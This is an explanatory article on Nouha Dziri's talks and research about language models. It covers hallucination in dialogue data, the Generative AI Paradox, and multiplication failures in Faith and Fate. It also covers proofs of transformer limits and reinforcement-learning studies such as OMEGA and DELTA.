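# Nouha Dziri's talks and interviews on the reasoning limits and safety of language models

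## The talks, and their starting point in hallucination

Nouha Dziri is a computer scientist who studies the abilities, limits and safety of large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text by training on huge amounts of it. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Most LLMs, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. In lectures, panels and interviews, Dziri has argued that these models often succeed by reusing patterns from their training and do poorly on problems unlike the ones they trained on. These "out-of-distribution" problems may, for example, be longer than the training examples or need a different method. Since 2024, Dziri has similarly argued that the training meant to make models refuse harmful requests fails when a request looks unfamiliar.

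Dziri earned a doctorate at the University of Alberta under Osmar Zaiane, with periods at Google Research, Microsoft Research and the Montreal institute Mila. The thesis, *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models* (2023), dealt with chatbots that lose track of a conversation or state falsehoods. Dziri then joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to work with Yejin Choi. According to Dziri's home page from that period, the job grew to include co-leading work on OLMo, the institute's open language model, in safety and post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. In 2026 Dziri moved to Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses.

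### Appearances from 2019 to 2026

Dziri's own list of her talks runs from December 2019, when she lectured on consistency in dialogue systems at DeepMind's Montreal office, to November 2025. The early talks are about faithful dialogue, meaning chatbots that keep to their sources. The main one is *Towards Building Faithful Conversational Models*, a Stanford seminar from June 2022, of which only an abstract remains.

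From the autumn of 2023, Dziri's talks were about the limits of transformers. Dziri presented *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper on why models fail at problems with many steps, in Pittsburgh, in Edinburgh, at the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. The abstracts for the Pittsburgh lecture in October 2023 and the Edinburgh seminar six weeks later share much of their wording. A Cambridge talk, given over Zoom in May 2024, added a second paper, and the talk's full abstract is still online. In March 2025 Dziri was the first guest on a new podcast, Women in AI Research. The podcast's *All Episodes* page describes a conversation about reasoning, factuality and the ethics of deploying LLMs, but doesn't include Dziri's answers.

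A third group of talks concerns models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward. The group includes a July 2025 talk on OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems, at an Apple workshop, and a 2026 keynote at the ODSC conference. In July 2026 Dziri also spoke on *Understanding and Improving Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML; the conference page has a slot for a video but no abstract. The last group is about the safety of agents, which are LLMs that act through tools such as a browser or a file system. Dziri joined a working group on agent safety at a Mozilla and Columbia University meeting in November 2024, and lectured on the subject in November 2025 for IVADO, a Montreal research consortium.

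An abstract is usually written weeks before the talk and summarizes in a few sentences what the speaker plans to say. The evidence for the claims is in the papers Dziri presented in the talks, and in her essays and press interviews.

### What counts as reasoning

Much of the argument depends on what "reasoning" means. Machine learning has formal accounts of learning and generalisation, but Fereydooni, Ghaznavai and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, find no clear and consistent definition or measure of reasoning ability. The abstract of *Learning to reason is hard* (2024), another researcher's lecture at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), defines reasoning as drawing conclusions efficiently by composing learned concepts, which suits Dziri's arguments. Composing here means breaking a problem into steps and combining the results correctly, and a task that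 requires this is called a compositional task.

The definition suggests two tests. The first is extrapolation, as when someone who has learned the steps of long multiplication applies them to numbers longer than any in the textbook. The second is efficiency, since a reasoner should not need to try thousands of approaches when a short procedure gives the answer directly.

Dziri considered both extrapolation and efficiency in a September 2024 essay about OpenAI's o1, *Have o1 Models Cracked Human Reasoning?* OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. On extrapolation, Dziri asked whether a model trained on five-digit multiplication could multiply six-digit numbers, and reported that o1 got an eight-digit problem wrong. Its answer began and ended with the right digits but was about a thousand times too large. On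 efficiency, Dziri objected that people solve such problems with a simple algorithm or a calculator, while o1 probably generated and scored a vast number of candidate chains.

The second objection is weaker, partly because it rests on a guess about how o1 worked, which Dziri labelled as speculation. The two tests can also give different results, since a search that uses a lot of computation but keeps succeeding on harder problems passes the first and fails the second. Dziri conceded that the method doesn't matter to most users as long as the answer is good, but said it matters to researchers who must decide how to build the next system.

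### Where hallucinations come from

Before this work, Dziri studied hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or that the source given to the model does not support. A true statement therefore counts as a hallucination if the source does not contain it, and this affects the numbers.

In her Stanford talk, Dziri explained where hallucinations originate using a study she wrote with Milton and colleagues, *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022). They examined three collections of English conversations commonly used to train chatbots: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Crowdworkers had produced the conversations, using a snippet of text as the source for what they said. Two linguists read samples of the replies and judged whether the snippet supported each one fully, partly or not at all. They used separate labels for replies that were too vague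 to judge and for replies that kept to the snippet but did not fit the conversation.

More than 60% of the human replies contained hallucination. When crowdworkers repeated the linguists' exercise on 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, the figure rose from 62% to 74.4%. Between 51% and 62% of the hallucinations, depending on the collection, were what linguists call disclosure, meaning opinions, feelings and personal experiences. Disclosure is harmless when a crowdworker mentions a love of surfing to make conversation, but a chatbot that learns to say the same thing is making it up.

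The researchers then trained three models, GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL, on each collection and had the same linguists judge 200 replies from each. GPT-2 was an early general-purpose LLM from OpenAI. DoHA had extra components for reading the source document, and CTRL added control codes that steered GPT-2 towards supported statements.

| Replies with full or partial hallucination | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
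|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 thus added 15 to 19 percentage points to the hallucination already in the data. Its hallucinations were also more severe on Wizard of Wikipedia, where replies with no support at all rose from 19.7% among humans to 66% for GPT-2. CTRL did far better there, but about 42% of its replies were uncooperative, mostly because it copied chunks of the snippet regardless of what the other speaker had said. Dziri and colleagues suggested several reasons why models amplify hallucination, including that one wrong word leads to the next and that random sampling of words can miss the best-supported reply, but they left all of these for later work.

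This kind of comparison shows how much more hallucination a model produces than its data contains, but not how much would disappear if the data were clean. To find that out, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) cleaned the data and trained again in *FaithDial*. They hired crowdworkers to go through 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues and rewrite any chatbot reply that strayed from its source snippet. The workers had to paraphrase the snippet instead of copying it, and to admit ignorance where it held no answer. In one edited dialogue, the chatbot is asked whether it surfs and replies that it cannot because it is a virtual bot, then offers a fact about surfing. The workers changed 84.7% of the chatbot's replies. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original collection.

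Human judges found hallucination in 55.8% of replies from T5, a Google language model, after training on the original data, and in 23.2% after training on the edited data. Bad examples therefore caused more than half of the problem in this setting. Leftover errors in the edited data cannot explain all of the rest, because that data contained about 5.6% hallucination and the model produced roughly four times that, although the judging procedures differed somewhat. Adding a training objective that taught T5 to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones lowered the rate only a little further, to 19.9%. The gain was clearer on questions that the snippet could not answer. This variant handled 83.2% of them properly, compared with 33.3% for a T5 trained on the original data with a filter for noisy examples.

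A classifier that the team had trained to spot hallucinations flagged only 4.3% of the T5 model's replies, while human judges found hallucinations in 23.2%. The Stanford abstract includes a warning from a third project, the BEGIN benchmark, that existing automatic metrics do not reliably tell a supported paraphrase from an unsupported claim, and that they do worse when the source is long.

Dziri's press page (2025) lists a June 2024 interview with *Le Monde*, headlined with the question of whether to worry about the hallucinations of AIs like ChatGPT or Gemini. According to the standfirst, their answers regularly contain factual errors and pure inventions, which raises the questions of how big the problem is and whether anyone can overcome it. FaithDial supports a partial yes to the second question, for chatbots that answer from a fixed source.

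More recent accounts look beyond flawed datasets for the cause of hallucination. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's misinformation journal, treats hallucinations as a distinct form of misinformation, which probabilistic systems generate with no understanding of accuracy and no intent to deceive. This is consistent with the 2022 finding that some hallucinations remained after training on clean data. Developers now try to reduce hallucinations by improving training text, retrieving documents when the model answers, and correcting drafts afterwards. The 2022 percentages do not show how often a current assistant invents facts, because they describe small models that were given a snippet of text, and they count true but unsupported remarks as hallucinations. The newer article counts only inaccurate or fabricated content.

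### The Generative AI Paradox

A chatbot that writes well about things its source does not contain raises a broader suspicion, that skill in producing text may not bring understanding with it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by a group at the University of Washington and Ai2 that included Dziri, turned the suspicion into a hypothesis. Write g for performance at generating an answer to a task t, and u for performance on tests of understanding. Then:

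g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

This means that if a person and a model produce equally good answers, the person will do better on understanding by a margin ε large enough to matter.

The group measured understanding in two ways. In one, the selective test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote their own answers to a task and separately picked the right answer from a list. Crowdworkers rated the models' answers alongside the human-written answers that came with the datasets, and took the multiple-choice version themselves. In 10 of the 13 datasets, which covered tasks such as dialogue, summarisation and common sense, at least one model beat humans at writing answers but did worse than them at choosing. Both models did so in 7. The gap widened when the wrong options were subtle. On a news-summary task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time against easy distractors but only 19% of the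 time against hard ones, while people stayed accurate on both.

In the interrogative test, models wrote passages, and the researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions about its own passages that human judges had found correct. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then said the story mentions only one design. Crowdworkers answered questions about the models' passages more accurately than the models did.

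Failing such questions shows a weakness in reading, since the model had the passage it had written in front of it and people did better on the same text. The stronger contrast, between a model that cannot answer questions about its own work and a human author who can, rests on the researchers' untested assumption that people can answer simple questions about what they have written. The contrast is weaker still for images, because Midjourney made the pictures and different systems answered the questions, so no single model was tested on its understanding of what it had made.

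Some evidence points the other way, including work that the paper cites. Madaan and colleagues, including Dziri, had prompted models to criticise and improve their own drafts, which takes some ability to judge one's own output. The gap was also often larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4, so it may shrink as models improve, and both models are now several generations old. These objections leave intact the modest but useful claim that a model's writing ability is poor evidence of its ability to read or judge. The group's final hypothesis, that generation "may not be contingent upon" understanding, goes little further.

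Dziri based the Cambridge talk, *What it can create, it may not understand* (2024), on this paper and *Faith and Fate*. According to the abstract, the errors of otherwise impressive models are a sign of "more substantial limitations" rather than incidental. It ends with a caution against interpreting AI by analogy to human intelligence. That caution also applies to the tests, since using them assumes that multiple-choice questions measure the same thing in a model as in a person.

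The magazine *Science News* took up that difficulty two months later in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. Its reporter, Ananya, described a study of 11 LLMs in which merely reordering the answer options could change the scores. Dziri told Ananya that the models' behaviour is "a paradox compared to how humans actually operate", because people need understanding before they can write the correct text. Dziri also warned that a perfect benchmark score can create an illusion of ability, and wanted harder and more adversarial tests. Yanai Elazar, a colleague at Ai2, was more sceptical of benchmark testing in general, because a good result on a dataset shows only that the model does well on that dataset. If Elazar is right, the same limit applies to bad results, including those behind the paradox. One way round it is to set tasks in which researchers can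 check every intermediate step, and Dziri had used long multiplication for this purpose.

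## Why models fail at problems with many steps

Dziri used long multiplication as a main example in her *Faith and Fate* talks from 2023 to 2025. It follows a fixed procedure, and researchers can make it harder one digit at a time.

To solve a problem with many steps, a model must get the steps right and combine the results correctly. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri, Lu and colleagues, reports that models do this well when there are few steps and badly when there are many. Extra training on the same kind of problem does not fix this, so lack of practice cannot be the whole cause. The paper argues that when models do succeed, it is largely because they saw pieces of the same computation in training. It also argues that every step carries some risk of error, so a model will almost always get a long enough problem wrong.

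*Faith and Fate* concluded that transformers "could be inherently limited" at complex multi-step tasks. The paper's abstract says that performance "can" rapidly decay as tasks get more complex. Dziri used firmer wording in her abstract on the University of Edinburgh's *Faith and Fate* page, where she wrote that it "will rapidly decay".

### Drawing a multiplication as a graph

To measure the size of a problem, Dziri and colleagues drew its computation graph, a diagram in which each node is an intermediate result and each arrow leads from one result to another that uses it. The graph for 7 × 49 starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Arrows from the 7 and the 9 lead to their product, 63, which splits into a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry. Arrows from the 7 and the 4 lead to 28. Adding the carried 6 gives 34, which splits into a 4 to write down and a 3 to carry. Joining the digits gives 343. The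 graph has 11 nodes, and its longest path, from the 9 to the answer, has five steps.

The graph's depth is the length of its longest path. The average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, and it roughly measures how many results the solver must handle at once. For this graph, it is 2.2.

Long multiplication requires one single-digit product for every pair of digits, one from each number. The example above requires 2, a three-digit by three-digit problem requires 9, and a five-digit by five-digit problem requires 25. The products must then be added, with carrying. Doubling the length of both numbers quadruples the number of products.

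### The 2023 results

The researchers used two other tasks. One was a logic puzzle about a row of houses, in which the solver works out from clues who lives where, what pet they keep and so on. The other was to pick numbers from a list to get the highest possible total without choosing two that are next to each other. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. Dynamic programming solves this efficiently by working backwards through the list and keeping the best total so far at each position.

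They tested GPT-4 and other models between January and May 2023. The multiplication scores below come from *Faith and fate* (2023), Dziri's blog post for Ai2. The puzzle scores come from Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, for which Dziri gave an interview.

| Problem | GPT-4 accuracy, early 2023 |
|---|---|
| Three-digit × three-digit multiplication | 59% |
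| Four-digit × four-digit multiplication | 4% |
| Puzzle with 2 houses, 2 attributes each | 100% |
| Puzzle with 4 houses, 4 attributes each | 10% |
| Puzzle with 5 houses, 5 attributes each | 0% |

Showing GPT-4 a few examples with the steps written out raised its score on three-digit multiplication from 59% to 92%, but accuracy on the hardest problems stayed near zero.

To test whether more training would help, the team trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. These included three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit problems, but none that needed more than nine single-digit products. GPT-3 then did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but it scored 2% on four-digit by three-digit problems, which need 12 single-digit products. The team found the same pattern on the other two tasks, and also when it trained the model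 on worked solutions.

The team ruled out two simple explanations for these failures. Models sometimes start to generalize long after they have mastered their training examples, an effect known as grokking, so the team kept training GPT-3 for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000. It still failed on larger problems. LLMs also process numbers in chunks that may not line up with the digits, so the team trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million examples with each digit separate. It could not even do three-digit multiplication.

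Cost limited the experiments. Training GPT-3 on every multiplication problem up to five digits by five digits would have cost about $12 million, or $700 million with worked steps. The experiments therefore show that a few models failed to extend what they had learned under particular kinds of training, not that no transformer could.

### Matching pieces of earlier computations

Dziri and colleagues attribute the models' successes to linearized subgraph matching, in which a model strings together remembered pieces of computation from its training without having learned the general procedure. For example, a model trained on 7 × 149 has already seen most of the computation graph for 7 × 49, including the carried 6 and the 34.

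To test this, the researchers counted how often each intermediate result in a model's working appeared in the training data along with everything that led to it. In multiplication and the list task, these matches were much more common for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong.

This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation, and the researchers could not look inside the models. Part of the gap may also come from the method. The paper takes the pieces from the model's own working, and a piece that contains a mistake cannot match training examples that are all correct. Wrong answers would therefore show fewer matches even if the model had been applying the procedure but making errors.

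The evidence on guessable digits is cleaner. Dziri and colleagues calculated how much of the uncertainty about each digit of a product disappears once you know certain digits of the two numbers. They called this relative information gain:

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input digits X are known. A score of 1 means that X determines Y. The last digits of the two numbers score 1 for the last digit of the product. For example, any number ending in 7 times any number ending in 9 ends in 3. For four-digit numbers, the first digits score 0.79 for the first digit of the product, but the last digits score only 0.10 for the product's second-to-last digit. A model can therefore get both ends of an answer right with very little computation, and the models the team tested often got the ends right and the rest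 wrong. The o1 error that Dziri described in 2024 followed the same pattern.

Later work found the same pattern during training. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on four-digit multiplication and tracked each digit of the answer. The models learned the first digit and the last two almost immediately, and eventually learned the third-to-last, but they never learned the four in between. Those middle digits depend on many products and on everything carried over from the right.

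### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step does not affect the odds at the next. The chance that it gets 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all correct | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
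| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks. A model that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without error. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps.

Dziri and colleagues proved a more careful version for procedures that repeat one step. Let ε be the chance of getting a step wrong, and c the highest chance of returning to the right result after a mistake. As the number of steps grows, the highest possible chance of a correct answer falls towards c/(c + ε). They argued that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate result leads back to the right one only by luck. If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, the limit is about 9%. But c may be far larger if a model can notice and repair its mistakes, and a c of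 10% would raise the limit to about 91%. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on models being poor at correcting themselves.

The paper's own results give some reason for doubt. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the written steps. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign of memorization. That may be right, but it also means that a mistake in the steps did not always lead to a wrong answer.

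When Sinha and colleagues tested both assumptions, the simple calculation proved too optimistic for the models they used. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. The models didn't need to plan anything, and most were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without thinking first. Errors were not independent either, since models made more mistakes after the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation.

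Earlier mistakes in the conversation did not affect models trained to think before answering. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, its thinking version, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Sinha and colleagues concluded that many apparent failures of reasoning are failures to carry out a known plan accurately. Their task was simple addition, so it cannot show that the same models would find the plan themselves.

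In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to the 37% argument, which they attribute to both Dziri and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They argue that only 5% to 10% of the words in ordinary text depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as a text goes on. If only 9 of 100 words carry a 1% risk of error, the chance of getting all of them right is about 91%. The paper is a synthesis of other people's results, though, and its argument suits essays better than multiplication, where nearly every digit matters.

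Research on self-correction is mixed. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), growing evidence suggests that models are poor at fixing their own errors without an outside check, and stronger models may make errors that are harder to fix. But in experiments in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a mistake late in a chain of thought did more harm than the same mistake at the start, the opposite of what we would expect if early mistakes simply grew along the chain.

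### What the proofs rule out

The error argument would apply to any solver that makes mistakes, including a person. Other researchers have asked what the transformer design itself can compute.

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied questions such as "When was Frédéric Chopin's father born?", where the answer to one question becomes the input to another. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, several channels called attention heads carry information from other words to each word's position.

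Their proof uses an example with three people. Grace knows who everyone's father is, Faye knows when each father was born, and Xavier has to answer the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Faye does not know which father matters, so she must send every father's birth date. With n fathers and n possible birth dates, that takes about n log₂ n bits. A single layer can pass along only H(d + 1)p bits, where H is the number of heads, d is how many numbers each head produces and p is the number of bits in each. If this is less than n log₂ n, the layer must get some questions wrong. For example, a layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass along 12,480 bits, so it must make errors once n exceeds about 1,220.

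Modern LLMs have dozens of layers, but the proof covers models with only one. For deeper models, Peng and colleagues relied on L ≠ NL, a widely believed but unproven claim about computer memory. If it is true, transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot reliably solve large enough versions of certain problems, such as working out whether a series of permitted moves leads from one position to another.

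Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit without relying on a conjecture. For any fixed number of layers L, they described a task with L nested lookups that an L-layer transformer cannot do unless its width grows with the length of the prompt. One extra layer makes the task easy. The theorem concerns how requirements grow, and it guarantees failure only for impractically long prompts. For a two-layer model with Hdp equal to 1,000, that means prompts of at least 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens, the word pieces that models read.

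These proofs do not explain why GPT-4 failed at multiplication. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that integer multiplication belongs to TC⁰. Theorists use this class of problems to describe what transformers with a fixed number of layers can do. Dziri and colleagues acknowledged that transformers could in principle express all three of their tasks.

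In experiments on four-digit multiplication, Bai and colleagues found that the obstacle was the training method. With standard training, their two-layer model got less than 1% of the answers right, and a 12-layer model did no better. They then trained the two-layer model on worked solutions and removed the written steps a few at a time, until it had to do all of them internally. It reached 100% accuracy. The result does not show that the model could multiply numbers longer than those it had practised.

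Chain of thought also expands the range of problems a transformer can solve. A transformer can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a word, but each word it writes becomes input for the next one. In Chen and colleagues' nested-lookup task, a single layer succeeds if it can write out L steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that longer chains let transformers solve harder problems. Haotian Ye, who worked on an earlier proof of this kind, cautioned in the Quanta article that such results describe what a model could do in theory, and that training determines how close it gets.

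The later proofs and the results for thinking models count against one of Dziri's stronger claims, although it fit the 2023 experiments well enough. In the Ai2 post, Dziri wrote that producing text one word at a time creates an inherent difficulty that step-by-step solutions cannot resolve.

### Whether there is a hard limit

The Quanta article's subheading describes the research as suggesting "a hard limit" to the models' abilities. Dziri was more cautious in the article, saying that on hard tasks models "might not be able to reason beyond what they have seen" in training, or may produce an approximation that can be wrong. Dziri also said that if researchers work out how models perform a task, "we can probably fix them". The article describes Dziri's findings only for models trained solely to predict the next word, which excludes those trained further by reinforcement learning.

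There is also direct evidence that transformers can combine skills in new ways. In *How Capable Can a Transformer Become?*, Ramesh, Khona and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of simple functions and tested them on combinations they had not seen. With some training data, the models generalized to a huge number of new combinations, and they did better when they wrote out intermediate results. This contradicts the broader idea that transformers can only repeat combinations from training. It is compatible with the multiplication results, because those tested models on larger problems, not on new combinations of familiar functions.

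Models can also do better on larger problems, at least when adding numbers. The Quanta article describes how Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland gave a model extra information about each digit's position in the input. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the change.

### Later results, with and without tools

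Newer models still have trouble with long or unfamiliar problems. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that thinking models such as o1 and R1 failed at simple tasks, such as counting words, when the tasks were long enough.

The researchers also took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is easy, since each purple one can meet a yellow one and all become maroon. Models did well on the originals but often failed the easy versions by reusing the original reasoning. Every model did better when the researchers kept the logic of the easy versions but changed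 the story, for example to one about football fans. This is better evidence of pattern matching than the 2023 frequency counts, because changing the wording alone changed the result.

In *ZebraLogic* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among models without extended reasoning, solving 36.2% of the house puzzles overall and 1% of the largest. Distracting clues can also make puzzles harder. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on puzzles with eight houses than on smaller ones with distracting clues. The researchers suggested that the models may have seen ordinary puzzles in training but not the version with distractions.

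None of these scores describes the leading models of late 2026. *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, from September 2026, still treats the house puzzles as challenging for strong models, but it bases this on the 2025 ZebraLogic scores.

Tools make the length of a problem matter much less. A model that can run code can multiply two numbers of any length by writing one line, and Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be doing this. For house puzzles, *Logic.py* (2025) pairs a language model with a constraint solver, a program that searches for an arrangement satisfying all the clues. Dziri and colleagues had similarly recommended in 2023 that developers combine transformers with planning modules and use transformers where a solution takes only a few steps.

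## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new ways to reason

The models that failed at multiplication in 2023 had learned from examples that researchers gave them. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so it could in principle find methods that nobody has shown it. Dziri discussed this kind of training in the September 2024 essay on o1, the first major model trained this way to reason at length.

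### Better reasoning or more attempts

Dziri called o1 "extremely powerful and different from any other models". The essay cites Yuntian Deng's tests of long multiplication, in which the smaller o1-mini multiplied numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. Dziri expected search and reinforcement learning to work well in mathematics and programming, where success is easy to measure, and less well in areas such as writing and medicine.

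The main doubt about o1 was whether it reasoned better or just tried more often. Dziri gave the example of a model that gets only one answer in 1,000 right. If a scoring program can pick out that answer, the whole system looks excellent, though the model is no better than before. Dziri asked whether this was "real improvement or just clever filtering".

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is:

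1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 4,600. More attempts don't help if the chance is zero, so problems that a model never solves are the best place to look for evidence that training has taught it something new.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new ways to reason. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which Dziri co-wrote, describes a finding by Yue and colleagues that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their original versions when each gets one attempt, but the originals catch up or pull ahead when each gets many. On this sceptical view, the training only helps a model find answers it could already reach.

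### OMEGA and three kinds of unfamiliar problem

Dziri spoke about this question at Apple's July 2025 workshop on reasoning and planning. The talk is not among the eight workshop recordings Apple later posted, so the best record is the paper behind it, *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses 40 problem generators, covering six areas of mathematics from arithmetic to logic puzzles, to control what a model practised on and then test it on problems that differed in a particular way. It adapts three kinds of generalization from Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

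| Kind of generalization | Practice problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: a harder version of a known problem | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional: a combination of known skills | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
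| Transformative: a problem that needs a new method | Count the five-letter words you can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts | Count the n-letter words you can make from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each |

You can solve the practice problem about words by going through the cases: words with three Cs, words with two, and so on. In the test problem, the number of cases grows with n, so it is easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the ones that use too many copies of a letter. There are only three of those, each a single letter repeated n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

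The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 problems for each experiment. On harder versions of known problems, the gains were large but uneven. The model initially solved 30% of the house puzzles. Training added 61 percentage points on puzzles like those it had practised and 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training stopped helping as difficulty rose. For greatest common divisors, practice on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but practice on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 at 3%.

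The model's score on problems about rotated polygons started at 13% and rose by nearly 70 points with training. Its scores on problems that combined two practised skills mostly rose by about 6 points or not at all. It did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots.

On problems that needed a new method, accuracy usually stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points on one set, but the researchers found that the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on some of the simpler problems. On another set, about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% before training to 40% afterwards, while accuracy on the familiar kind of problem rose by 56 points. The model probably started with a workable approach, and training pushed it towards the one it had practised.

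These results come from small models and short training runs, so they do not show what a leading laboratory could achieve. The team also tested four stronger models from early 2025, without training them further, and found that accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero as problems got more complex. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix rank, calculation fell from about 65% of the reasoning text on the easiest problems to less than 40% on the hardest, while guesses about the answer took up a larger share. R1's calculations remained accurate. This complicates the argument that models fail at long problems because small errors add up, since R1 often seems to have failed because it stopped calculating.

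### DELTA and the problem of sparse rewards

One reason for weak results may be the reward. Reinforcement learning for reasoning often uses a sparse reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem. Training then compares the reward r for each attempt with the group's average, r̄:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

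GRPO usually also divides this by the spread of the rewards. Attempts with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Without that division, if one attempt out of 16 succeeds, its A is 15/16 and the others get −1/16. If all 16 fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A dense reward gives credit for partial progress. This is easy to arrange in programming, because a program can pass some tests and fail others. Sun, Cao and colleagues built DELTA, a set of programming problems, partly to test whether dense rewards could help with problems a model never solves.

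One group of problems comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape into a factory. The player sorts the robots using parts that remove tape from the front of the strip and parts that add tape to the end. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen them before. In a typical puzzle, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a pattern such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

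Qwen3-4B, another small model, failed all 100 test puzzles of this type with 128 attempts at each. Training it with a pass/fail reward did not help. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed. The new reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct.

That was still enough for the pass/fail reward to start working. Each training step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would produce at least one correct program in about half of the steps. After the switch back to pass/fail, the success rate stayed below 1% for around 450 steps and then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. Dziri's team had looked for this kind of late jump, called grokking, with multiplication in 2023 but did not find it.

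Dziri described the experiment in a keynote at the ODSC conference in April 2026. According to an attendee's notes, published by Bochman (2026) as *Towards Trustworthy LLMs*, the dense-reward warm-up took models "from zero to around 80%" before the return to pass/fail reward produced full solutions. The 80% is most likely the share of individual tests passed, since models solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles at that stage, according to the paper.

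This is good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent. Before training, the model failed all 12,800 attempts. If the puzzles were equally hard, a success rate above about 0.02% would very probably have produced at least one correct program. A sceptic could still argue that the model learned to express a familiar idea in an unfamiliar language, since the puzzles resemble finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science.

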